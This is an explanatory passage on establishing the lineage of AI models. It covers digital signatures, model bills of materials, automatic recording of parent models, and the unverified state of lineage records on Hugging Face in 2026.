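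A digital signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures would make the source of a model or lineage record easier to establish, but a developer can sign a flawed model or a false record. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who falsely claims to have made the parent of someone else's successful model. A signature would identify who made the claim, but checking the claim would require evidence from the models themselves.

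A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its parents, training data and software. Of the three measures, it would add the most links to the graph, including links for distillation and shared training data. Chen and colleagues recommend that sites display one for every model, along with the model's version history, licence, performance and known risks.

A bill of materials has the same weakness as the existing records if developers must fill it in by hand. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* predicts that forcing developers to document their models would fail, and notes that such a requirement would not help with the millions of models already published. Software that automatically records the parent model during fine-tuning or quantisation would avoid much of this problem for new models.

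In late 2026, Hugging Face still did not require or verify lineage records. Bin Adil and Aamir described the parent field as optional and unverified in July, and Ogawa and colleagues wrote in November that there was no way to check what developers reported. Outside tools covered only a tiny part of the site. In July, modelDNA's public family tree contained 55 models, while Hugging Face had about 2.9 million.
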